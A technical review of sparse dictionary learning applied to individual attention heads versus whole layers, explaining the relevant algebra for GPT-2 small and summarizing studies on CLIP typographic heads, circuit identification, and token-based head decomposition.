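# Sparse dictionaries for individual attention heads: what they show about what each head writes

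## What an attention head writes and how a sparse dictionary describes it

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have often treated the head as a natural unit to study. But a head's output at each token is a vector of unlabelled numbers. Sparse dictionary learning is one way to interpret these vectors. It learns a large set of directions and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction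 stands for something a person can name.

Researchers have applied the method to single heads, to whole layers of heads, and to small units that replace heads. They disagree about which of these accurately describes what each head contributes, and much of the disagreement comes from simple arithmetic, which GPT-2 small illustrates. That model, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. It is tiny by present standards, but much of the work on attention dictionaries uses it.

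### The residual stream and the head's write

GPT-2 small holds a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and after the last layer a linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

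A head's contribution takes three steps. Let $x_j$ be the residual vector at position $j$ (strictly, the vector after a normalisation that rescales it before each layer). The head multiplies $x_j$ by a 64 × 768 matrix $W_V$, which gives every token a value vector of 64 numbers. It then averages the value vectors of the current token $i$ and the tokens before it, with attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one:

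$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

This $z_i$ is the head output. A 768 × 64 output matrix $W_O$ then maps it back to the width of the residual stream. The product $W_O z_i$ is the head write, the vector that the model adds to the residual stream at position $i$. The literature uses "head output" loosely for both vectors, but here it means only $z_i$.

Standard software hides the fact that heads write separately. It stacks the twelve $z$ vectors of a layer into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and multiplies that by a single 768 × 768 matrix. Cut the matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one for each head, and the product comes apart:

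$$\left[\,W_O^1 \;\cdots\; W_O^{12}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h z^h .$$

So the layer's output is the sum of the twelve heads' writes, plus an output bias that is the same at every token and belongs to no head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stacked version computes the same thing more efficiently.

The same algebra limits what each head can write. A write is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $W_O^h$, with the entries of $z$ as weights, so all of a head's writes lie in one subspace of at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the 12 heads of one layer could in principle divide the stream between them without overlapping, but in practice they overlap. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of attention layers' outputs, a count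 of the dimensions that a set of vectors uses, and found it to be around 60 percent of the full width in several model families, including GPT-2. Across layers, overlap is unavoidable, because the model's 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total and share the same 768.

The 64 numbers in $z$ don't have individual meanings. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $R$, we can replace $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, and the head will produce exactly the same writes from different $z$ vectors. Ordinary training does not favour a version in which each coordinate has a meaning, but training can be changed to do so. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) trained models of 125 million parameters in which a sigmoid keeps each value coordinate between 0 and 1. With some further pressure towards selectivity, 44 to 62 percent of the coordinates became recognisable detectors. Ordinary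 heads have no such constraint, so their meaningful directions, if there are any, have to come from the data.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

The attention weights come from a separate computation. The head multiplies the residual vectors by two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to get a query for the current token and a key for each candidate source. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and converts the results into weights with a softmax:

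$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

This part of the head, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, which is the product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves from those positions.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) gives an example from a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, using a sentence that begins "If that's his attitude, then". In the QK circuit, the query at "then" matches the key at "If", so "If" gets a large attention weight. The OV circuit transforms the residual vector at "If" and writes the result at "then", where later layers can detect that a conditional is under way. Here "If" determines both where the head attends and what it writes, but these can also depend on different properties.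 For a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective, which the paper also mentions, the head attends based on position and moves information that depends on the word's meaning.

The OV circuit acts on the source token, and the destination token affects the output only through the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues found evidence of this in one-layer models, where a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A dictionary fitted to head outputs therefore describes the content the head moved but can't by itself explain why the head attended where it did. The vector $z$ is also an average, so when a head spreads its attention over five tokens, its output blends five value vectors. Even a head with a simple job can then produce a vector that no single label fits and that is better described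 as a sum of several parts.

### Why a dictionary needs more features than dimensions

The vector $z$ has 64 dimensions, so at most 64 directions can be mutually perpendicular. If a head wrote at most 64 distinct things, each could have its own direction, and a rotation of $z$ would be enough to read them off. The argument for using a sparse dictionary instead depends on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

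Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, it stored more of them, not all at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours. Sparsity limits this interference because rarely active features are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors that remain. The data in these experiments were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

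If superposition does occur in a head, the list of directions has to be longer than 64, which is what "overcomplete" means. But with, say, 2,000 candidate directions and 64 numbers to explain, infinitely many combinations fit any vector perfectly. Requiring that only a few directions be active at once makes the task solvable, and compressed sensing in signal processing relies on the same requirement. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that runs on billions of examples. The paper also saw an advantage in using a weaker algorithm, because a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot read.

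Wang and colleagues note that dictionaries have been useful across many models, but that this is not a direct test of superposition. A sparse sum that fits well could be a convenient summary of vectors that the model organises in some other way.

### The sparse autoencoder and its scores

The approximation is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes a vector $x$ of length $d$ (64 for one head's $z$) and passes it through $m$ hidden units, with $m$ much larger than $d$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes an activation for each feature,

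$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\right),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\, d_k .$$

Each $d_k$ is a direction of length one. A feature thus has two vectors attached to it. The encoder's row tests whether the feature is present, and the decoder's direction is what the feature contributes when it is. Training minimises

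$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x).$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activation, so that a feature stays at zero unless it earns its place. Fixing the length of the directions closes a loophole, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate. The L1 penalty has a side effect, because it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence and so biases activations downwards. The TopK version avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest encoder values on each input:

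$$f(x) = \operatorname{TopK}\!\left(W_e x + b_e\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The optional last term discourages dead features, entries that never activate over a long sample of text.

The training objective does not determine how many features a dictionary should have. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) called it non-obvious how to choose the number without splitting one true feature into several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the order of the features is also arbitrary. Feature 301 in one head's dictionary therefore has no relation to feature 301 in another's, and finding out whether two heads write the same thing requires comparing directions or activations.

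Two scores recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and lower means sparser. It needs care when the units differ: twelve per-head dictionaries with an L0 of 5 each use 60 features per token for the layer, while a single dictionary for the whole layer might use 20. Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction preserves of what the model needs. It starts from the model's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

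$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{reconstruction}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{intact})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{deleted}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{intact})},$$

where the three losses are those of the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, of the untouched model, and of the model with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent and a vector of zeros scores 0. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, their dictionary had an L0 of 20 and recovered 76 percent, so about a quarter of the damage from deleting the layer's attention output remained. The score is a ratio, and its denominator depends on what the experimenter deletes. Removing a whole attention layer can hurt a great deal. Removing one head of 144 may hardly change the loss, and a percentage of almost nothing is a shaky number.

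### Where to fit the dictionary

Training an SAE requires a choice of vectors, and attention offers four obvious ones.

The narrowest place to fit a dictionary is the $z$ of a single head. Friedman and colleagues fitted a separate SAE to the $z$ of every head in GPT-2 small. Everything a head writes passes through its $z$, so a dictionary fitted there has access to all of it, and each feature clearly belongs to that head. But such a dictionary can't show how heads jointly write content. If two heads each supply half of some piece of content, each dictionary records a fragment, and neither shows that the fragments belong together.

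Fitting a dictionary to the head's write instead of $z$ describes the same content in the coordinates of the residual stream. Any dictionary for $z$ converts into one for the write by multiplying its directions by $W_O$, but the two fits measure error differently. An SAE on $z$ minimises $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2$, while one on the write minimises $\lVert W_O (z - \hat{z}) \rVert^2$, which gives less weight to errors in directions that $W_O$ shrinks. The matrix $R$ from earlier can stretch distances between $z$ vectors without changing any write, so a fit to $z$ depends partly on an arbitrary result of training that does not affect a fit to writes. Writes from different heads also lie in the same space, so the heads can share a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used one autoencoder for the outputs of all heads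 and reduced each output to the index of its strongest feature. A drawback of fitting to writes is that a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average only a twelfth of its squared length inside a given head's 64-dimensional subspace, so a dictionary for one head's writes that starts from random directions starts mostly outside that subspace.

Kissane and colleagues joined the twelve $z$ vectors of a layer into one vector of 768 numbers because they wanted a method that would still work if the model represents a feature as a combination of several heads' outputs. Each feature direction then consists of twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head, and the sizes of the slices suggest which heads are involved. A layer dictionary can show combinations of heads that per-head dictionaries miss, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to any particular head. Its objective also sums the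 squared error over all the slices, so it can leave a head with short output vectors almost undescribed while adding little to the total error.

The last option is the layer's summed output, after the output matrix. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) fitted dictionaries of 24,576 features (32 × 768) to this vector in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The vector is worth studying because it is what later layers receive from attention, but it doesn't show which head wrote what. If one head writes a vector and another writes its negative, the two cancel, and no dictionary fitted to the sum can recover them. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features here as in the joined $z$, since one is a linear transformation of the other, but they preferred $z$ because it keeps the heads apart. Their expectation now looks a little optimistic,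 because Wang and colleagues traced the low effective rank of attention outputs largely to the output matrix, which compresses the joined $z$ further. Content in the directions that the matrix shrinks can be prominent before it and nearly absent after it.

These technical options reflect different views about the right unit to study. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) favor the head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, they argue that the architecture sends information through separate low-dimensional subspaces, each with its own attention pattern, and that a single encoder for all the heads mixes information that the model keeps separate. They therefore give each head its own encoder in their design for the image encoder of CLIP, a vision-language model, and use one joint decoder to predict the layer's summed output. Kissane and colleagues represent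 the view that one should start with the layer, learning features from all its heads together and then using the weights to work out which heads each feature belongs to.

A third group doubts that heads are meaningful units. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads its attention operations over several heads and each head carries parts of several operations. They replace a layer's heads with thousands of small ones that each write along a single direction. If they are right, a per-head dictionary can reconstruct a head's output perfectly and still list only fragments of operations.

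## The case for one dictionary per head

When each head has its own dictionary, as in the work of Friedman and colleagues, nobody has to assign features to heads afterwards. Supporters also argue that the features are easier to trace back to the input and less likely to mix unrelated content.

### Tracing a feature through one head

For a feature with encoder row $w$, the match with the head output is, apart from constant bias terms,

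$$w^\top z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\big(w^\top W_V x_j\big).$$

Each term multiplies the attention weight on a source token by how well that token's value vector fits the feature. The sum is exact, so if a feature is active at "then", researchers can calculate how much of its activation came from "If". The feature's direction then passes through a single output matrix. A feature in a layer dictionary for GPT-2 small combines the outputs of twelve heads, so the same calculation involves twelve attention patterns, and one source token can contribute through several of them.

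A second argument concerns what a head does to content it picks up. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, consider a feature that the residual stream holds as a fixed direction $d$, with strength $\alpha_j$ at token $j$. The head's write then contains

$$\Big(\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\alpha_j\Big)\, W_O W_V\, d .$$

Attention changes only the size of this vector, so its direction, $W_O W_V d$, is the same in every context. This suits a sparse autoencoder, which can only represent content as a fixed direction with a varying activation.

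By the same algebra, a layer dictionary may need several features to represent a single feature in the stream. Each of the twelve heads multiplies $d$ by its own matrices and scales the result by its own attention, so the joined vector for the layer keeps a constant direction only if the twelve scales stay in proportion. When the heads attend to different tokens, that direction changes from one context to the next.

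This argument covers only features whose values a linear map can already recover, because Saurez and colleagues define features that way. Their theorem doesn't establish how much of a head's content takes that form. In their one supporting experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual linear map. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 percent. With other random seeds, the model did arrive at a linear arrangement. A linear readout therefore seems to push a network towards fixed directions, but this was a small model trained on one arithmetic task.

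### Keeping heads from mixing

Liu and colleagues argue for separate encoders because a shared encoder can mix signals from different heads. They assume that a model gives different jobs to different heads, so that in an image model one head might respond to the shape of a cat and another to the printed word "cat". An encoder that reads both heads can learn a single feature that adds the two signals. This feature becomes active for both photographs of cats and signs that mention them, so the images that activate it have no single visible thing in common. Sparsity encourages this whenever the two signals often occur together, because one active feature is sparser than two. Separate encoders prevent it because each encoder row reads only one head.

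Separate encoders prevent features from mixing signals from different heads, but if one head does two jobs, a feature in its dictionary can still mix those. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that separate encoders guarantee features with a single meaning. Others also dispute their assumption about how heads divide the work. Where heads write content jointly, a feature that adds their signals is correct.

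Separate dictionaries also have the practical benefit of smaller encoders. In a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, an encoder row needs 64 weights for one head and 768 for the whole layer, so separate encoders have a twelfth of the weights for the same total number of features.

### What the separation costs

Suppose three heads together write a piece of content that has length $a$ in the layer's joined vector. If it is split evenly, each head's slice has length $a/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58a$. A layer dictionary can describe the content with one feature of activation $a$, while per-head dictionaries need three features of activation $0.58a$. This raises L0 from 1 to 3 and the total L1 penalty from $\lambda a$ to about $1.73\lambda a$. With TopK, the content takes up three of the allowed active features instead of one.

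The L1 penalty also distorts small pieces proportionally more. For a single active feature, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates large and small activations by the same amount. Splitting the content into three makes that error larger relative to each piece, and any piece smaller than $\lambda/2$ disappears from the reconstruction. Per-head dictionaries with an L1 penalty therefore perform worst on content that many heads each contribute a little to.

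### A transcoder with one encoder per head

The most detailed test of the approach so far comes from vision. CLIP learns to match images with captions. Its image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a class token whose final vector represents the whole image. Because captions often repeat text that appears in images, CLIP also learns to recognize written words, which makes it easy to fool. In an example from Liu and colleagues, CLIP classifies a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written over the picture. They wanted to find the heads that make CLIP vulnerable to such typographic attacks, without using labelled images.

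In their dictionary for a layer with $H$ heads, each encoder $E_h$ reads only its own head's output $z^h$, and the joint decoder $D$ combines the active features:

$$f = \operatorname{TopK}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} E_1 z^1 \\ \vdots \\ E_H z^H \end{bmatrix} + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{o} = D f + b_d .$$

The target is the layer's summed output, $o = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert o - \hat{o} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

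A dictionary that predicts a later vector from an earlier one is called a transcoder. Liu and colleagues used 16 times as many features as dimensions, kept the 128 largest activations, and set $\lambda$ to zero, as is usual with TopK. The formula applies TopK to all the heads together, so a head that is very active on an image can account for most of the 128 activations kept. They trained one transcoder on ImageNet images for each layer in the last fifth of five CLIP models. The heads' outputs are less alike in those layers than in earlier ones, which is consistent with a division of labour, though Liu and colleagues mention this only as context.

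The joint decoder makes this only a partial case of per-head fitting. Each feature reads one head, but its decoder direction can point anywhere in the residual stream, including directions that head cannot write to. If heads 3 and 5 usually respond to the same images, a feature that reads head 3 can learn to predict part of what head 5 wrote. The sparsity penalty also encourages this, because one feature can represent a joint write by several heads and avoid the extra penalty worked out above. So the encoder row shows what the feature detects in its head, but the decoder direction does not reliably show what that head wrote. A strict per-head version would restrict each feature's decoder direction to the column space of its own head's $W_O^h$. This would not change how Liu and colleagues locate typographic heads, since their scores use only the encoder rows and the images that activate each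 feature.

### Finding the heads that read

A feature's clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP image embeddings of each pair of images that activate it. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images resemble one another, while a feature for lettering scores low because it activates on images as varied as book covers, shop signs and watermarked photographs. A head's score is the average over its features, and a head counts as typographic if its score is more than one standard deviation below its layer's mean.

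The text attribution score is more direct. Liu and colleagues add a strip of text at the edge of each image, so they know which patches contain it. If $a_j$ is the class token's attention to patch $j$ and $g_j = w^\top v_j$ is the match between that patch's value vector $v_j$ and the feature, then the gradient of the feature's input with respect to the attention score $s_j$ before the softmax is

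$$a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big).$$

The gradient for a patch is positive when more attention to that patch would strengthen the feature. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the average positive gradient on text patches with the average on the other patches. It relies on each feature having a single attention pattern, which a per-head dictionary provides.

To test the selection, Liu and colleagues made the class token in the chosen heads attend only to itself. On 171 photographs of household objects with misleading sticky notes, the five CLIP models' average accuracy at identifying the object rose from 45.6 percent to 82.4 percent with heads chosen by clarity, and to 75.8 percent with heads chosen by text attribution. On three other sets of attacked images, accuracy rose from between 55 and 58 percent to between 70 and 77 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5 percent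 to 80.5 and 81.1 percent, respectively, for heads chosen by clarity and by text attribution. Dyslexify, an earlier method that picks heads by their attention weights and needs labelled images, reached 63.7 percent on the sticky-note photographs when Liu and colleagues ran it, and 70.7 percent as originally reported.

Random sets of the same number of heads did much worse. Over twenty draws per model, their average effect on the researchers' own synthetic set of attacked images was negative in three of the five models and never better than 7.9 points. But in the largest model, the best random draw came within 0.2 points of the selected heads. The approach also helped less in the image encoders of larger vision-language systems. Switching off the selected heads improved answers about attacked images by 1 to 2.5 points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but made no difference in InternVL3.5. In the 12-billion-parameter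 Gemma model, one random draw did about as well as the selected heads on two of the three difficulty levels.

As whole units, these heads seem to respond to lettering rather than to particular words. In the smallest CLIP model, the text attribution score ranked the heads almost identically when scrambled letters replaced real words (a correlation of 0.98). Plain borders also gave a fairly good ranking in that model, which suggests that some of its "typographic" heads respond to edges in general. Individual features were more specific. Liu and colleagues pasted 100 different words onto images and found that, in one late layer of the same model, 69 percent of the features that respond to text had the same word on at least half of their ten strongest images.

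This specificity supports using a dictionary for each head. Liu and colleagues also tried to locate text with one average direction per head, and got an AUC (area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) between 0.37 and 0.65. Detectors built on individual features scored 0.74 to 0.92. Averaging many word-specific directions loses most of the distinctions the head makes.

### The comparison with a layer-wide dictionary

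None of this shows that separate encoders were necessary. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a second transcoder on the same data, with the same numbers of total and active features, but with one encoder over all the heads. They assigned each of its features to the head that contributed most. To judge each method's ranking of the heads, they switched off each head on its own and measured how much object accuracy recovered. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and this measured effect, for a small and a large CLIP model.

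| Method for ranking heads | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, separate encoders | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution, one encoder per layer | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Clarity, separate encoders | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity, one encoder per layer | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Separate encoders bring no advantage with text attribution. Switching off the group of heads chosen with the layer-wide dictionary recovered slightly more accuracy, 14.4 points compared with 12.5 in the small model and 17.6 compared with 15.3 in the large one. A method that uses no dictionary ranked the heads better than either. Separate encoders do help the clarity score, which is much less accurate when the features mix heads. This advantage matters because clarity is the only one of these scores that requires no rendered text, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the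 paper's claim that the comparison shows the head to be the right unit.

The layer-wide dictionary also reconstructed the layer's output better, leaving 17 to 23 percent less of the variance unexplained. The gap shows that features that read several heads at once were useful and that training exploited them. Some improvement was expected, because an encoder that reads all the heads can imitate the separate ones by setting most of its weights to zero. On average, the head that contributed most to a feature supplied only 10 to 14 percent of it, compared with 6 to 8 percent if all heads contributed equally. Liu and colleagues describe this as contamination. It could also mean that the heads write much of their content jointly, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

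### Dictionaries for single heads in language models

Saurez and colleagues fitted TopK autoencoders with no shared parts to individual heads in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 small. Their training sentences described something without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". After training, they passed the class names (such as "France") through the model and the dictionary, and assigned each sentence to the class name whose active features best matched its own. This works only if the head writes similar content for the name and for the description.

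The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from the best single head on four of the eight tasks. The "raw" rows apply the same matching procedure to the head outputs themselves, after subtracting the average over the class names.

| | Animals | Countries | Languages | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, dictionary | 92 | 76 | 94 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 84 | 83 | 89 | 52 |
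| Mistral-7B, dictionary | 82 | 74 | 98 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B, raw | 76 | 81 | 98 | 50 |
| GPT-2 small, dictionary | 27 | 40 | 84 | 18 |
| GPT-2 small, raw | 25 | 38 | 88 | 17 |

In the larger models, the dictionaries clearly keep information about the class, even though they were trained without the class names. However, they don't consistently make that information easier to find. In Llama-3-8B, the dictionary did better than the raw outputs on four of the eight tasks and worse on the other four. GPT-2 small scores close to chance on emotions and barely above chance on animals. Choosing the best of many heads also inflates the scores. If the predictions from GPT-2 small's 144 heads were independent random guesses on 300 sentences with six classes, the best head would score about 22 percent.

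Saurez and colleagues also compared the 32 features that a class name activated most strongly in a Llama head with the 32 that appeared most often in sentences about that class. The two lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Some of the shared features could be common to all animals, so the counts alone don't show that the features tell the classes apart. The classification test is better evidence, but it measures only whether the encoding preserves the class, which is much easier than reconstructing what the head wrote. The datasets are also small, between 195 and 360 sentences each, so these dictionaries describe the heads only on a narrow range of text.

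### One dictionary for all heads, applied to each separately

A shared dictionary can also keep heads separate, as long as the encoder processes one head's vector at a time. O'Neill and Bui used this approach in their 2024 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They wanted to find circuits, the sets of heads that a model uses for a particular task, using tasks for which earlier researchers had identified the heads by hand.

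One of these is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" with "Sam". The negative examples replace the second "Elon" with a third name, which leaves no obviously correct answer. For each sentence, O'Neill and Bui recorded the vectors that all 144 heads wrote to the residual stream and averaged each head's vectors over the token positions. They trained a single autoencoder on the averaged vectors from only ten sentences. It had 200 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so it compressed them instead of providing an overcomplete dictionary.

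Keeping only the strongest feature gave each head one integer code per sentence. A head's score was the number of distinct codes it used only in positive examples, divided by the number of distinct codes it used in total. After a softmax over the heads' scores, the heads above a threshold formed the predicted circuit. A second version counted pairs of codes that occurred together in two heads.

The method recovered the known circuits well by the standards of the time. Its AUC was higher than those of three existing methods on three tasks, except that ACDC, which removes connections one by one, did better with pairs on a task about Python documentation. The method took seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC took hours. For indirect objects, it selected 40 heads, compared with 26 in the circuit found by hand. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from altered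 sentences, the model still favoured the correct name by 3.62 logits, compared with 3.55 for the intact model and 4.11 for the hand-made circuit. The selection included two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, which ACDC had found only at settings that also included many irrelevant heads. On a task about completing years with a larger number, the method selected 29 heads, compared with 9 in the hand-made circuit.

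The codes are much weaker as descriptions of what heads write. Averaging over positions removes information about where in the sentence a head acted, and keeping one feature discards the rest of the write. In the task about years, the learned activations separated the examples almost perfectly by century, although the correct answer depends mainly on the last two digits. Simple differences between the heads' average writes on positive and negative sentences also reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85 on two of the tasks, given about 500 examples. The codes are therefore an efficient way to detect that a head behaves differently on a task, but they don't show what it contributes.

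### A fixed dictionary of words

One could also skip training and use directions whose meaning is already known. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the unembedding matrix, the model's final map to token scores. Each token $t$ has a row $u_t$ in this matrix, and a vector along $u_t$ raises that token's score. Since heads write into the same space, one can approximate their writes as sums of a few of these rows.

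The procedure is an old one from signal processing, called matching pursuit, in a version that handles many examples at once. For one head, it begins with the head's writes on a set of prompts, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. At the start the remainders $r_s$ are simply these averaged writes, one for each prompt $s$. The loop then chooses the token whose direction matches the remainders best across all the prompts,

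$$t^{*} = \arg\max_t \sum_s \lvert r_s^\top u_t \rvert ,$$

adds it to the list, refits the coefficients of every token on the list by least squares, and subtracts the new approximation from the original writes to get new remainders. It repeats this until the list has reached a set length. Because each choice depends on what the earlier tokens failed to explain, the list contains fewer near-duplicates than one would get by taking the highest-scoring tokens directly, which is what the widely used logit lens does.

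With trivia questions as prompts, the first five tokens for one head in Mistral-7B were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". Another head gave five month names, and a third gave "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". To find heads for a chosen subject, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to a list of relevant words, run the loop, typically for 50 steps, and rank the heads by the share of variance the approximation explains.

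The rankings were tested by reversing the sign of everything the chosen heads wrote. When the eight heads ranked highest for country names (0.8 percent of the model's heads) were reversed, performance fell noticeably on trivia questions whose answer is a country and more slowly on other questions. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered performance equally on both kinds of question, and reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect. For toxic language, reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66 percent of the original on one set of prompts and 49 percent on another. The corresponding figures were 71 and 68 percent for heads chosen with the logit lens, and a median of 113 and 95 percent for random heads.

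The same method also worked on image captions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Multiplying the output of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. The original caption for one photograph was "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater", and after the reversal the new caption did not mention the sweater's colour.

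A fixed dictionary describes every head with the same list of words, so researchers can compare two heads without first matching their features, as they would have to with separately trained dictionaries. However, it can only find content that resembles a prediction about the next token. Some heads write information for later heads to use, such as which word came before the current one, and that information need not lie along the direction of any word. The edits are also imprecise, because reversing a head changes everything it writes. Reversing the country heads made answers to other trivia questions worse, which shows that these heads contribute more than country names. Basile and colleagues list the method's dependence on good word lists and the simplicity of its edits among its limitations.

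## The case for one dictionary per layer, with features assigned to heads

In a 2024 ICML workshop paper, Kissane and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the joined head outputs of each layer in GPT-2 small, so that each dictionary could capture content that several heads write together. They also introduced two ways of assigning the features to heads afterwards, one based on the dictionary's weights and one on its activations.

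Each dictionary took only one night to train on a single GPU. The dictionaries had 24,576 features each, except those for layers 5 and 7, which had 49,152 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 11). The training passages were 128 tokens long, so the training data included no examples of a head moving information further than that.

### Assigning features to heads by their weights

Each feature direction $d$ in a layer dictionary is made up of twelve slices, $d^1, \dots, d^{12}$, one per head. When the feature is active with strength $f$, it contributes $f d^h$ to the reconstruction of head $h$'s output. A head with a long slice therefore gets more of its reconstruction from this feature than a head with a short one. Weight-based head attribution converts the lengths into shares:

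$$s_h = \frac{\lVert d^h \rVert_2}{\sum_{g=1}^{12} \lVert d^g \rVert_2}.$$

If all the slices are equally long, every head scores 8.3 percent. Even when a feature belongs almost entirely to one head, that head scores well below 100 percent, because the lengths of the short slices add up. If one slice has length 0.98 and the other eleven have length 0.06 each, the first head has 96 percent of the squared length but scores only 60 percent.

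A more serious problem is that the slices describe head outputs before the output matrix is applied. For example, a feature of length one might have only two nonzero slices, of lengths 0.8 and 0.6. The first head's score is then 0.8/1.4, or 57 percent, and the second's is 0.6/1.4, or 43 percent. If the output matrix leaves the length of the first slice unchanged and doubles that of the second, then at an activation of 1 the feature represents a write of length 0.8 by the first head and 1.2 by the second, so the second head writes more despite its lower score.

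The score can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. If we double the second head's value matrix and halve its output matrix, its writes stay the same but its outputs become twice as long. The same feature then has slices in the ratio 0.8 to 1.2, and the scores become 40 and 60 percent. The score therefore measures which heads' outputs the feature helps to reconstruct, and is only a proxy for how much each head writes. Replacing $\lVert d^h \rVert$ with $\lVert W_O^h d^h \rVert$ in the formula corrects this, giving 40 and 60 percent in both versions of the example. The corrected score still compares only lengths, so two heads could score highly on a feature while their writes point in opposite directions and largely cancel.

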